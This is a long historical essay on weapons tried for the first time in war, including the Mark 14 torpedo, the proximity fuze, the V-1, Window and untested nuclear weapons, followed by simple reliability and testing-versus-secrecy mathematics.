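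The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked depth with a recorder in the practice head. The recorder also worked by pressure, and by bad luck it sat at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount. The two instruments therefore agreed, and both were accurate in a tank of still water. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as well, but when the holes in the nets showed a different depth from the recorder, the engineers believed the recorder. Heavier warheads added to the problem, because the bureau raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds in stages and the practice heads no longer matched the real ones.

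There had been a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned. Many hit the bottom, 90 feet down, and came up with mud on their noses. The officer the bureau sent to investigate blamed poor maintenance.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, had a submarine fire torpedoes at a fishing net. Three shots over two days showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had admitted to a four-foot error that spring, criticized his method. After the head of the navy intervened, it conceded on August 1 that the error was 10 feet. By then American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, but these shots hadn't established the error because a captain at a periscope can't see how far below the target a torpedo has passed.

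### The magnetic exploder

For a while the depth error seemed to explain all the failures. The bureau had advised captains to aim 10 feet below the enemy's keel, and because the torpedoes ran 10 feet deeper than set, they could pass too far down for even a perfect exploder to react. Once captains corrected for depth, the torpedoes ran closer to the hull, but many exploded before reaching it, sometimes 50 feet short.

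The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field as it neared a ship. How sharply that part changes, and where, depends on the angle of the earth's field. At Newport the field points steeply downward, which suited the device because the sharpest change then comes close to the keel. Nearer the equator, where many of the submarines fought, the field is almost flat and the sharpest change comes elsewhere. Newport had done most of its testing locally. It also sent the cruiser Indianapolis to the tropics for about 100 trial shots, but the torpedoes carried instruments instead of warheads.

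A torpedo that explodes early looks much like one that hits its target. In April 1943 the American submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at Japanese aircraft carriers from about half a mile away, and its crew heard seven explosions. Intelligence later showed that all seven had been premature. Submariners thought about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 percent. Neither estimate is very reliable, because captains could not easily tell a premature explosion from a hit.

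In December 1941 one submarine captain switched off the magnetic feature of his torpedoes on his own authority, and got into trouble for it. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to do the same. Those based in Australia kept using it for months longer under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop it.

### The contact exploder

With the magnetic feature off, the torpedo relied on a simpler mechanism meant to fire when it struck a hull. Until then, torpedoes that ran deep had missed their targets, and those that went off early had exploded before the contact mechanism could fail. As late as mid-1943, according to Rowland and Boyd, the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots.

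On July 24, 1943, the submarine Tinosa met an unescorted tanker, one of Japan's largest. The submarine's captain, Lawrence Daspit, fired six torpedoes in two groups and stopped the tanker. He then moved to a textbook position, 875 yards away and square to the tanker's side, and fired nine more, watching each through the periscope. None exploded. He took his last torpedo back for experts to examine, and they found nothing wrong with it.

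Lockwood, now at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe at the end of August. The third was a dud, and a diver attached a line to it so that the crew could haul it up and take it apart. Lockwood's staff also filled warheads with sand, fitted working exploders and dropped them 90 feet from a crane onto a steel plate, which they hit at about the speed of a Mark 14. Seven in ten exploders failed when the warheads struck squarely, but only about half as many failed when the plate was at an angle.

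The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. The design had worked at 33.5 knots, but at 46 knots the force of a square hit almost doubled, which was enough to bend the guides that held the pin. Captains who followed their training and fired from directly abeam therefore got the most duds. Lockwood told them to aim for glancing hits until his workshops could make a lighter pin, which took weeks. The bureau combined it with a stronger spring, and the torpedo was reliable by early 1944 and stayed in service until 1980.

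American submarines still sank some 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping before the last fault came to light, so the early Mark 14 torpedo was bad but not useless. William Blandy, who ran the Bureau of Ordnance for the first two years of the war, nonetheless told the Newport torpedo station that much of the testing could and should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard again without a test in conditions as close as possible to battle.

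### German and British torpedoes

Germany's torpedoes had failed in much the same way off Norway in April 1940. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, sent almost every boat he had to support the German invasion. They made more than 30 attacks on British warships and transports and sank almost nothing. Günther Prien, who had sunk a battleship in its harbor six months earlier, found a line of transports at anchor in a fjord and fired four torpedoes at them with no effect. He reloaded and fired four more, one of which went off course and exploded against a cliff.

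German torpedoes, like American ones, had faults in depth control, the magnetic exploder and the contact exploder. Dönitz later wrote that the torpedo inspectorate had accepted the contact exploder after two test shots in 1928. Another Naval Submarine League article records that he called the early testing methods "criminal". The navy court-martialed and punished four senior officers.

The German and American torpedo faults differed in detail, so the two navies probably had not just copied the same bad design. The German contact exploder failed on glancing hits, where the American one did best. The German torpedoes ran deep because the air pressure inside a submarine rose when it stayed down for many hours, and some of that air leaked into the depth gauge's reference chamber. Peacetime exercises seldom kept a boat under for so long, and the Germans did not trace the fault until early 1942.

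Britain learned by accident that its magnetic torpedo exploder could go off too early. In May 1941 aircraft hunting the battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield by mistake. Several of their torpedoes blew up on hitting the water, and the cruiser escaped unharmed. The crews changed to contact exploders for the next attack, which wrecked the Bismarck's steering.

### The proximity fuze

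An antiaircraft shell with an ordinary fuze explodes after a set time, so gunners have to predict exactly when it will reach the target. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of the shell. It sent out a continuous signal, picked up the reflection from an aircraft, and set off the charge when the combined signal became strong enough, at about 70 feet. The glass vacuum tubes inside had to survive being fired from a gun.

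The physicist Merle Tuve began work on the proximity fuze in August 1940, leading a civilian group called Section T. Its main sponsor was the Bureau of Ordnance, which was also responsible for the Mark 14, but Section T was not isolated as Newport was. In 1941, according to Allard's *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, Tuve demanded "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers, arguing that civilians could not foresee every difficulty. The navy gave him Commander William Parsons, who later armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight.

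The group tested individual components and then whole fuzes. At first it fired shells over water and checked whether the reflection from the surface set them off on the way down. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from the laboratory that grew out of Section T, describes the more realistic targets that followed: a full-size aircraft hung from a balloon in April 1942, and later chicken-wire copies of aircraft strung between towers. In August the cruiser Cleveland fired at three radio-controlled aircraft over Chesapeake Bay and destroyed them all on the first day. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, nobody had hit one of the drone squadron's aircraft before, and the squadron refused to send any more.

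The early fuzes often failed. NavWeaps gives a success rate of 52 percent in January 1942, when the bureau ordered production, and NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, reports 70 percent for the trial production batches. A gun crew could tolerate that rate because it fired many shells at each aircraft, and a dud wasted only one of them. The magnetic exploder had also scored 50 percent, but with one success in two shots, which is very little evidence of how the device would usually perform.

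Testing of the proximity fuze continued after production began. In October 1942 factories made about 500 fuzes a day, and the navy flew a tenth of them to its proving ground in Virginia for test firing. Three scientists, newly commissioned as naval officers, accompanied the first 5,000 shells to the Pacific and taught crews to use them. On January 5, 1943, the cruiser Helena shot down a Japanese dive bomber, which HistoryNet calls the first enemy aircraft deliberately brought down by a near miss.

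The American and British chiefs of staff had banned the fuze anywhere the enemy might recover a dud. According to Allen's article for the Warfare History Network, American air force generals were particularly worried that Germany would copy it and use it against their bombers. Ships could use it because their duds sank. Its designers also made the shell destroy itself if it missed. The navy started in the Pacific partly because it thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to have equipment that could detect or jam the signal, so early combat there also served as a trial for Europe. The Allies kept to the rule until December 1944, when they began using the fuze against German troops on land.

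### The V-1

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried almost a ton of explosive. German engineers had flown it many times from Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, since December 1942, and the Allies learned about it from these trials. One test missile came down on the Danish island of Bornholm in August 1943, and a Danish naval officer photographed it for the Allies. British codebreakers also read the reports of German radar crews tracking the flights, and the scientist R. V. Jones could use them to work out the missile's speed and accuracy. That winter Allied bombers wrecked most of the launch sites in northern France, and the Germans had to build simpler ones.

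The German high command wanted to respond quickly to the Allied landings of June 6, 1944. The V-1 regiment was to open fire on the night of June 12 from more than 50 ramps, but bombing had disrupted the railways, vital equipment was late, and the crews had had no time to test the new sites. Most accounts agree that they launched ten V-1s. About five crashed almost at once, another disappeared on the way, and four reached England, where one killed six people in east London. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, joked about how little the attack had achieved.

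The regiment paused for three days to get the ramps into working order, then launched 244 V-1s in about a day. Some 45 crashed soon after takeoff, 144 crossed the English coast, and 73 came down in the London area. The share lost at launch had fallen from about a half to less than a fifth. The missile had not changed, so the trouble on the first night lay mainly with supplies and preparation. The failed debut did the Germans little harm, because the British could do almost nothing new in three days.

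Over the summer the British defenses improved much faster than the V-1 did. In mid-July commanders moved the guns to the south coast, where they could use the proximity fuze because duds would fall into the sea. According to one post in the online discussion *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*, the share of V-1s destroyed in the coastal gun belt rose from 17 percent at first to 74 percent by the end. The guns' new American radar and aiming computers also contributed. On August 28 only four of more than 90 approaching V-1s reached London. But Germany had launched thousands by then, and the campaign killed about 6,000 people.

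### Window

Window was the British code name for strips of foil-backed paper that bombers dropped to confuse radar. A metal strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long. The German radar that directed guns and night fighters used a wavelength of about 53 centimeters, so a strip a little under a foot long gave a strong echo. A cloud of these strips looked like a fleet of bombers on radar.

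British scientists had shown by early 1942 that the strips worked, using their own aircraft and radar. In February 1942 paratroopers raided Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back parts of a German radar set. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland in a night fighter with its radar intact, which let the British test the strips against it.

Window, the metal strips that aircraft dropped to confuse radar, worked so well in tests that British commanders were afraid to use it. British radar was just as vulnerable, and anyone who picked up a strip could copy it, so Fighter Command wanted to wait until it had better radar. Germany had meanwhile invented the same device, called Düppel, and kept it secret for the same reason.

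Churchill finally approved its use in July 1943. On the night of July 24, the British sent 791 bombers to Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of strips every minute. German radar operators saw far more echoes than they could sort out. The British lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 percent. At the loss rate of about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city, they would have lost nearly 50.

Unlike the German generals at Ypres, the British were ready to exploit their surprise, and their bombers came back three more times in the next ten days. The raids killed roughly 40,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on the second night. The first use went almost perfectly, but most of the advantage was gone within months. British losses rose with each raid, to 17, 28 and then 30 aircraft, although a thunderstorm caused some of the last losses. The Germans sent up fighters that searched by eye in the light of fires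 and searchlights, and by the following winter they had a new airborne radar on a longer wavelength that the standard strips did not affect.

### What separated the failures from the successes

The tests that found two of the Mark 14 torpedo's faults needed only a fishing net, a crane and some sand. The navy couldn't afford to blow up a $10,000 torpedo every week, but it could afford these tests, and Newport could have done them behind its own fences in 1935 without showing a foreign power anything. Secrecy did harm mainly by keeping out people who might have suggested such tests.

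An independent tester would probably have helped even without a larger budget. Newport designed, built and tested the torpedo, and its depth check had the same error it was supposed to detect. More groups were involved in testing the fuze, including staff at a separate proving ground and officers who expected to use it in battle, though Section T ran many of the tests itself. Germany's V-1 engineers tested often, but they launched from working ramps at home rather than from new ramps supplied by a bombed railway.

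Window needed much less testing because it had no moving parts and the physics was the same over Hamburg as over England. But the proximity fuze was at least as complicated as the magnetic exploder and still worked, so simplicity cannot be essential. The fuze's designers made up for its complexity with an enormous number of test firings, which were practical because each one used up only a shell.

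A better planner could probably have found the Mark 14's faults on paper. Milford points out that the theory behind the depth error was available in the 1930s, though most of the designers probably did not know it. Calculating the extra force of a faster impact takes a line of arithmetic, and navigators had long had charts of the earth's magnetic field. Matthews, drawing on a television documentary, reports that the navy consulted Albert Einstein, who quickly saw that the firing mechanism was deforming on impact and suggested a cushioning space in the nose. This is weak evidence, and by then Einstein would have known that the torpedoes were failing. The German leak would have been harder to predict, because a planner would first have had to ask how a long day underwater affected the air inside a submarine, and then whether that air could get into the torpedo.

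## Nuclear weapons used or stockpiled without a full test

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, was of a design that had never been exploded. William Parsons, the naval officer from the proximity fuze project, armed it during the flight. It exploded with the force of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT and killed tens of thousands of people. The explosion is the best historical evidence that a radically new weapon can work the first time. Yet Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, would not send its other design, a plutonium bomb, into combat without first exploding one in the desert.

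### Why the uranium bomb went untested

The uranium bomb, Little Boy, worked like a gun. It fired one piece of uranium at another, and together the two were big enough for an explosive chain reaction. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, explains that Los Alamos tested every component but never the whole weapon. The most important tests were the "Dragon" experiments, in which physicists produced a very brief runaway chain reaction in the laboratory. The scientists had therefore already seen the new physics on a small scale, and much of the rest of the design was gunnery. Dick Malenfant, a retired Los Alamos physicist, told Carr that the Dragon experiments gave the final proof that the bomb would work.

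A faulty fuze or a crash could have made the bomb fail, so Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, goes too far in calling its success a mathematical certainty. Parsons armed the bomb in the air because he had seen loaded bombers crash on takeoff and feared that a fire could set it off. The crews rehearsed the delivery, partly over Japan, where from late July they dropped large conventional bombs shaped like the plutonium weapon on targets. The Japanese could see these trials but had no reason to think they were more than ordinary raids.

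A full test would also have used up the weapon, since the United States had enough enriched uranium that summer for only one. The designers had, in effect, used extra uranium to be certain that the bomb would work. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes the design as wasteful and quotes a wartime memo in which the physicist Norman Ramsey warned that such bombs would become available too slowly to have much military effect.

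### Trinity

Los Alamos had also hoped to build a gun-type plutonium bomb, a design that looked sound on paper. In 1944, a year before the bomb could have been dropped, small-scale measurements by Emilio Segrè showed that it would not work. Some of the plutonium atoms split on their own and would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had come fully together.

The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. This was much harder to get right, and after hundreds of experiments most of the scientists were still not confident enough to use it untested. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, gave two reasons for testing the bomb: the step from small experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous, and a failure over Japan would lose the surprise and might leave the enemy with a large amount of plutonium.

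The staff rehearsed the Trinity test. On May 7, 1945, they blew up 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to calibrate their instruments and study fallout. A stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early, so they lost some data. On July 14, two days before Trinity, they imploded a full-size copy of the bomb without plutonium. The first results suggested that the real bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, the chief theorist, reanalyzed the data and concluded that it would probably work. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, bet the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a month's salary against $10 that his part of the bomb would work.

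The scientists also ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Science Musings (1992) lists bets of 45,000 tons by Edward Teller, 8,000 by Bethe and 300 by Oppenheimer. Ramsey reportedly bet on zero. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which Los Alamos National Laboratory says was the last number left when he arrived.

The official estimate of the yield in 1945 was 18.6 kilotons (Hutterer 2022, *Revising Trinity*). It rose to 21 in 1963, and in 2021 Los Alamos chemists put it at 24.8, give or take 2, after analyzing glass that the explosion had made from desert sand. Bethe's bet was a third of the 2021 figure and Teller's was almost twice it. People bet for fun, so the pool was not a formal forecast, but some of the best-informed people in the world still disagreed by a factor of 150 about a device that worked. They had room to be wrong about its strength because a bomb a third as powerful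 would still have wrecked a city, but a plan that needs a precise result has no such margin.

The army could not hide the flash from the test, but it had prepared a press release blaming an ammunition dump. Newspapers printed a version of it the next day, although people more than 200 miles away had noticed the explosion. The story held because New Mexicans didn't know what an atomic bomb looked like and the Japanese were not there to see it. Soviet spies inside Los Alamos were a bigger threat to secrecy than the test. On August 9 an American bomber dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, and it also worked.

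### Other countries' first tests

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. Their first tests ranged from the United States' in 1945 to North Korea's in 2006, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Seven of the eight got a substantial explosion on the first attempt. Zhang (2007), in *North Korea's Oct. 9 Nuclear Test*, puts the usual yield of a first test at about 10 to 20 kilotons, although France's was several times larger.

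Before its first nuclear test, North Korea told China to expect a yield of 4 kilotons, according to Physics Today's *What we know about North Korea’s nuclear tests* (2009), but seismologists later estimated 0.5 to 0.8. The test was probably not rushed, since satellite photographs showed little change at the site over the previous year. North Korea's later tests had much higher yields.

The seven successes were not independent. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, made with help from spies. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and China had received Soviet help before the two countries fell out. After 1945 everyone also knew that a bomb was possible. Most governments waited to test until their scientists were confident in a fairly cautious design.

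Experienced nuclear powers had failures later, when they tried more ambitious designs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pyongyang's nukes* mentions an American misfire in 1951, a Soviet one in 1954, and Britain's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb in 1957, which produced a quarter of the expected yield.

### Livermore's three failures

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to bring in new ideas. Teller, who led its weapons design, wanted to try a uranium compound instead of the usual metal. The laboratory's first two devices, Ruth and Ray, differed only in the makeup of that compound.

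*Oops, Livermore fizzles* (Physics and History, 2020), by the Livermore historian Tom Ramos, describes the failed test of a nuclear device called Ruth in the spring of 1953. The designers wanted a yield of 1 or 2 kilotons because a small explosion would be easier to study. When a safety official asked how large it could possibly be, an engineer said 30 kilotons, so the crew put Ruth on a 300-foot tower. It produced about 80 tons and left the bottom of the tower standing. A second device, Ray, failed two weeks later. *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a list by the watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, gives both yields as about 200 tons, still far below the plan.

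Ramos says one big problem was a lack of data on how the compound behaved under extreme pressure. Physicists at the RAND Corporation had done extensive calculations to make up for the missing data. Richard Feynman had struggled with the same material during the war. The two devices relied on the same idea, so the second gave the laboratory little protection against a mistake in the first.

Livermore's third device, its first attempt at a hydrogen bomb, also fell far short in April 1954, yielding about 110 kilotons. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955. Its physicists were among the best in the country, but they could learn little from Los Alamos's years of earlier tests about a material that nobody had yet compressed in a bomb.

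### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb design called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equivalent to 15 megatons (15 million tons) of TNT, the largest in American testing. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the forecast as 5 or 6 megatons.

Most accounts attribute the difference to the designers, who supposedly did not know that the lithium-7 in the fuel would react along with the lithium-6 and add to the explosion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the risks of particle colliders, takes the story from the risk researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who used it as an example of an incomplete model.

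Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say it is false that lithium-7 explains Bravo's unexpectedly high yield. Both work at Los Alamos, and they agree that their predecessors knew little about lithium-7. One of the first papers to measure the relevant reactions came out on the day of the test, and its figure was about a seventh of the modern one. But when they simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with separate codes. They suspect the original calculations were wrong about something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure, but think the full reason may never be known.

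Outsiders can't check the detailed calculations. Spivey (2026), in *An academic approach*, lists two internal papers on the Bravo puzzle as restricted to readers with security clearances. *The Black Hole Case* also attributes the high yield of the next test in the series to lithium-7. That test gave 11 megatons, about three times its forecast, but Bates and Chadwick discuss only Bravo. Even so, agreement between two rival laboratories is better evidence than a story that historians have mostly repeated from one another.

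The old story does illustrate a useful distinction between reasoning badly from known facts, which a better planner could avoid, and lacking a fact that somebody has to measure. In practice the two overlap. By July 1954 Los Alamos had worked out nearly the modern figure for lithium-7, mostly from existing measurements, so a better team might have found it before the test. A laboratory experiment on a small sample of lithium confirmed the figure later that year. If the real trouble was how materials behave at pressures no laboratory of the time could reach, better reasoning would have helped less.

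The scientists knew how uncertain their yield estimate was. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo* that Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit on the yield in February for safety purposes, which allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists at the test, assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft had to stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think his assumption may have saved lives.

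Fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached several inhabited atolls downwind and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even if the yield had matched the forecast, because the smaller explosion would still have sent up an enormous cloud. The night before, the planners had considered the nearest atolls by name and decided that fallout would take too long to reach them.

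Ash from the Bravo test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists outside the American program used samples of it to work out roughly what kind of weapon had produced it.

### What satellites saw in South Africa and India

By the 1970s, satellites could find a nuclear test site before anyone had used it. In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed one that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the find and joined France and other governments in pressing South Africa to stop. South Africa abandoned the test shafts. Its officials later said that they didn't yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned to begin with a rehearsal that used none.

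South Africa went on to build six uranium bombs without a known full test, and then dismantled them around 1990. Like Little Boy, they used the gun principle, so its engineers could rely on laboratory tests and on what had happened at Hiroshima. They probably would have worked, but nobody ever used one, so they can't count as six successes. They didn't have to explode to be useful, either, because South Africa wanted them mainly to deter enemies and put pressure on Western governments. (In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some analysts suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help, but nobody has proved it.)

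India had tested one nuclear device, in 1974. In late 1995, American satellites spotted preparations for more tests at the same desert site, Pokhran. The American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to a senior Indian official, and the Indian government held off. India also learned from the photograph what had given its preparations away.

In 1998 Indian engineers worked mostly at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by morning, so the test site looked unchanged when satellites passed over. They put up camouflage, and visiting scientists wore army uniforms. American intelligence missed the preparations, and India set off three nuclear devices on May 11 and two more on May 13.

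India's hydrogen bomb may have failed in its first test, on May 11, 1998. India announced a yield of about 45 kilotons, but foreign seismologists thought that all of that day's explosions together were much smaller than India claimed. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped run the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of the announced yield. The Indian government denied this.

### Warheads without explosions

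The United States has not relied on explosive nuclear tests since it began a moratorium in September 1992, after 1,054 tests (Blume, 2022, *U.S. nuclear testing's devastating legacy lingers, 30 years after moratorium*). Engineers take some warheads out of service each year to look for faults. They can test most of a modern warhead's roughly 6,000 components as often as they like, because only the nuclear part produces a nuclear explosion. In "subcritical" experiments, they compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They then use computer simulations to predict from such results how the whole weapon would perform.

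Those simulations rely heavily on data from the old explosions. Hutterer quotes the Los Alamos chemist Hugh Selby as saying that modern physics calculations still use numbers from them, which is one reason his colleagues reexamined glass from the Trinity test. Scientists can also collect new data in the laboratory. AFCEA, a defense electronics association, reports that an experiment at Livermore, where giant lasers briefly produce nuclear fusion, exposed weapons-grade plutonium to fusion neutrons for the first time.

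People who ran the tests doubted that anything could replace them. In *Field Testing* (1983), Campbell, Diven and colleagues wrote that computers already modeled weapons closely, but that small changes in mass, shape or materials had produced surprises that only full tests found. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation arguing for more tests, Owens claimed that over a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had suffered reliability problems. One was the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles. Its worst fault, a common-cause failure in a mechanical safety device, affected a large share of the warheads.

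The best computers are now more than a billion times faster than those of 1983, so the warning about simulation is somewhat less persuasive. The W47 example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers can find a jammed safety device without a nuclear explosion. But the point about small changes still applies to new designs, since faster computers do not provide data on a material or shape that nobody has tried. These simulations came after more than a thousand explosions, which matters for anyone, including a future AI planner, who hopes to replace trials with simulation.

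Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* describes the competition to design a new "reliable replacement warhead." In 2007 the US government chose Livermore's more conservative design, which had an earlier test behind it, over a more creative one from Los Alamos that nobody had tested. Congress and the administration had agreed that the warhead would enter service without a test, although Congress later stopped funding it. The W93, a new submarine warhead now in development, is likewise supposed to draw on nuclear designs that the United States tested before 1992. So the laboratories can probably certify a new warhead without exploding it if it stays close to something that has already worked. But certification is still a judgment by experts, which nobody has checked with a full test since 1992, and experts have been wrong before. During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961,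 the United States approved some warheads without full tests. When testing resumed, some of them, including the W52, fell far short of their expected yield.

On October 30, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and does so in many ways that don't involve a nuclear explosion. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle it. Trump's energy secretary said the tests then planned would not be nuclear explosions.

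Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. China, for example, has carried out only about 45, so it would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. By 2026, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired, and the Trump administration had lifted earlier restrictions on pursuing new warheads, according to Business Report's *A new mission for fusion*. The United States has signed but never ratified the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

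On September 30, 2026, American scientists set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's warheads, said the purpose was to get better at detecting small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the explosion imitated a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a country muffles the shock by setting off a bomb inside a large underground space. The United States has accused China of secretly conducting such tests.

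## How many trials it takes to trust a new weapon

Reliability became a branch of engineering largely because military electronics kept failing in the Second World War and the Korean War. In 1952 the US Defense Department and the electronics industry set up a joint advisory group on the problem. In its 1957 report, the group urged the government to specify the reliability it wanted as a number and to test equipment against that number before accepting it. The mathematics behind these tests requires little more than school algebra.

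### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a torpedo works with probability R on each shot, independently of the others. The chance that it works n times in a row is then R^n. A torpedo that works 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of working ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that it is more than 90 percent reliable.

Testers therefore ask how long a run has to be before a bad weapon would almost certainly have failed at least once. If they want confidence C that the reliability is at least R, they need R^n to be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

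n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Testers need 29 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon is at least 90 percent reliable. They need 59 to show 95 percent reliability and 299 to show 99 percent. Dividing three by the acceptable failure rate gives roughly the same numbers. If one shot fails, testers need 46 shots in total to show 90 percent reliability, or 93 to show 95 percent.

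Good weapons can also fail this test. A torpedo that is 95 percent reliable has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 shots without a failure, so its makers have to aim well above the reliability they hope to prove. Very small tests prove almost nothing. The Mark 14 exploder worked in one of two live shots, a result compatible with any reliability from about 3 to 97 percent.

But the rule leaves out everything people know apart from the trial results. Los Alamos had good reasons to trust its uranium bomb without a full test. The rule therefore shows how much confidence trials alone can justify, and a well-informed engineer may reasonably have more.

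### Chains, backups and shared faults

The chances of success for the independent steps of a plan multiply in the same way. A plan that needs all ten of its steps to work succeeds only 35 percent of the time if each step works 90 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time if each works 99 percent of the time. Engineers sometimes call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who helped design the V-1 and later worked on American missiles. It also helps explain why AI agents do worse on long tasks than on short ones.

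Planners can still do much of the testing in pieces. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 29 times without a failure, the evidence is as good as 29 successes of the whole plan, because a run like that is equally likely in both cases. This is useful for secrecy, since an army could rehearse the steps in ten different places without revealing the whole plan. But separate rehearsals would miss any problems that arise in going from one step to the next.

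None of this arithmetic holds for common-cause failures, like the worn rollers on the first tanks. Suppose each missile has a 10 percent chance of failing by itself. If the failures are independent, the chance that three missiles all fail is one in a thousand. Adding a 2 percent chance of a design fault that disables every missile raises that to about 2.1 percent, 21 times as high. Even if 30 missiles were fired, the chance that all of them fail would still be about 2 percent.

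Software is especially prone to this. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the Pentagon by a panel of statisticians and engineers, points out that a faulty piece of code fails the same way every time a given operation uses it. A backup computer running the same program will make the same mistake.

Shared faults also make the zero-failure rule less reliable, because firing 59 torpedoes in one bay tests them in only one body of water and one magnetic field. But shared faults can help in a chain of steps. If the ten steps, each 90 percent reliable, always failed together, the plan would work 90 percent of the time instead of 35 percent.

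### Growth through fixing

Most trials of a new weapon serve to find faults and fix them, so its reliability changes as testing goes on. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a pattern he had found in tests of complicated aircraft accessories. When he plotted the total number of failures against the total hours of testing, with both scales logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. In algebra,

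N = μT^β

where N is the number of failures so far, T is the hours of testing so far, and μ and β are constants that engineers fit to the data. The failure rate at any moment is μβT^(β − 1). If β is less than 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on, and this is called reliability growth.

If β is 0.5 and the first 100 hours of testing produce 10 failures, the formula predicts 100 failures in the first 10,000 hours. The average time between failures rises from 20 hours at 100 hours of testing to 200 hours at 10,000, so a tenfold improvement requires 100 times as much testing. The first tests bring the biggest gains because the most common faults tend to show up first.

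Testing alone does not make a weapon more reliable. Engineers have to work out why each failure happened, change the design and test again, and the change may introduce a new fault. Any gain in reliability also applies only to the test conditions. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test and improve a system in the cold and then try it in the heat, where it may be less reliable even though it has fewer faults than before.

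The formula also can't be used to predict how an untried design will perform in its debut. As T approaches zero, the failure rate it gives becomes infinite, which is impossible for a real machine. Engineers need a record of failures before they can use the formula to project later ones.

### Secrecy against testing

A simple model shows how planners might weigh the benefit of trials against the risk to the secret. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an untested weapon has a 50 percent chance of working, and each trial removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure. After n trials its reliability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8^n. Suppose also that each trial carries a 5 percent risk that the enemy sees it and prepares a defense that ruins the attack. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

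(1 − 0.5 × 0.8^n) × 0.95^n

The attack's chance of success peaks at 65 percent after four trials. A fifth trial would raise the weapon's reliability from 79.5 to 83.6 percent, but the added risk of exposure slightly outweighs the gain. After 20 trials the weapon is nearly perfect, but the attack has only a 36 percent chance of success because the enemy has probably found out about the weapon. If nobody could see the trials, 20 of them would raise the chance of success above 99 percent.

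The best number of trials depends heavily on the risk of exposure. If each trial carries a 1 percent risk, planners should run 11 trials and can expect to succeed 86 percent of the time. If the risk is 20 percent, they should attack without testing, with a 50 percent chance of success.

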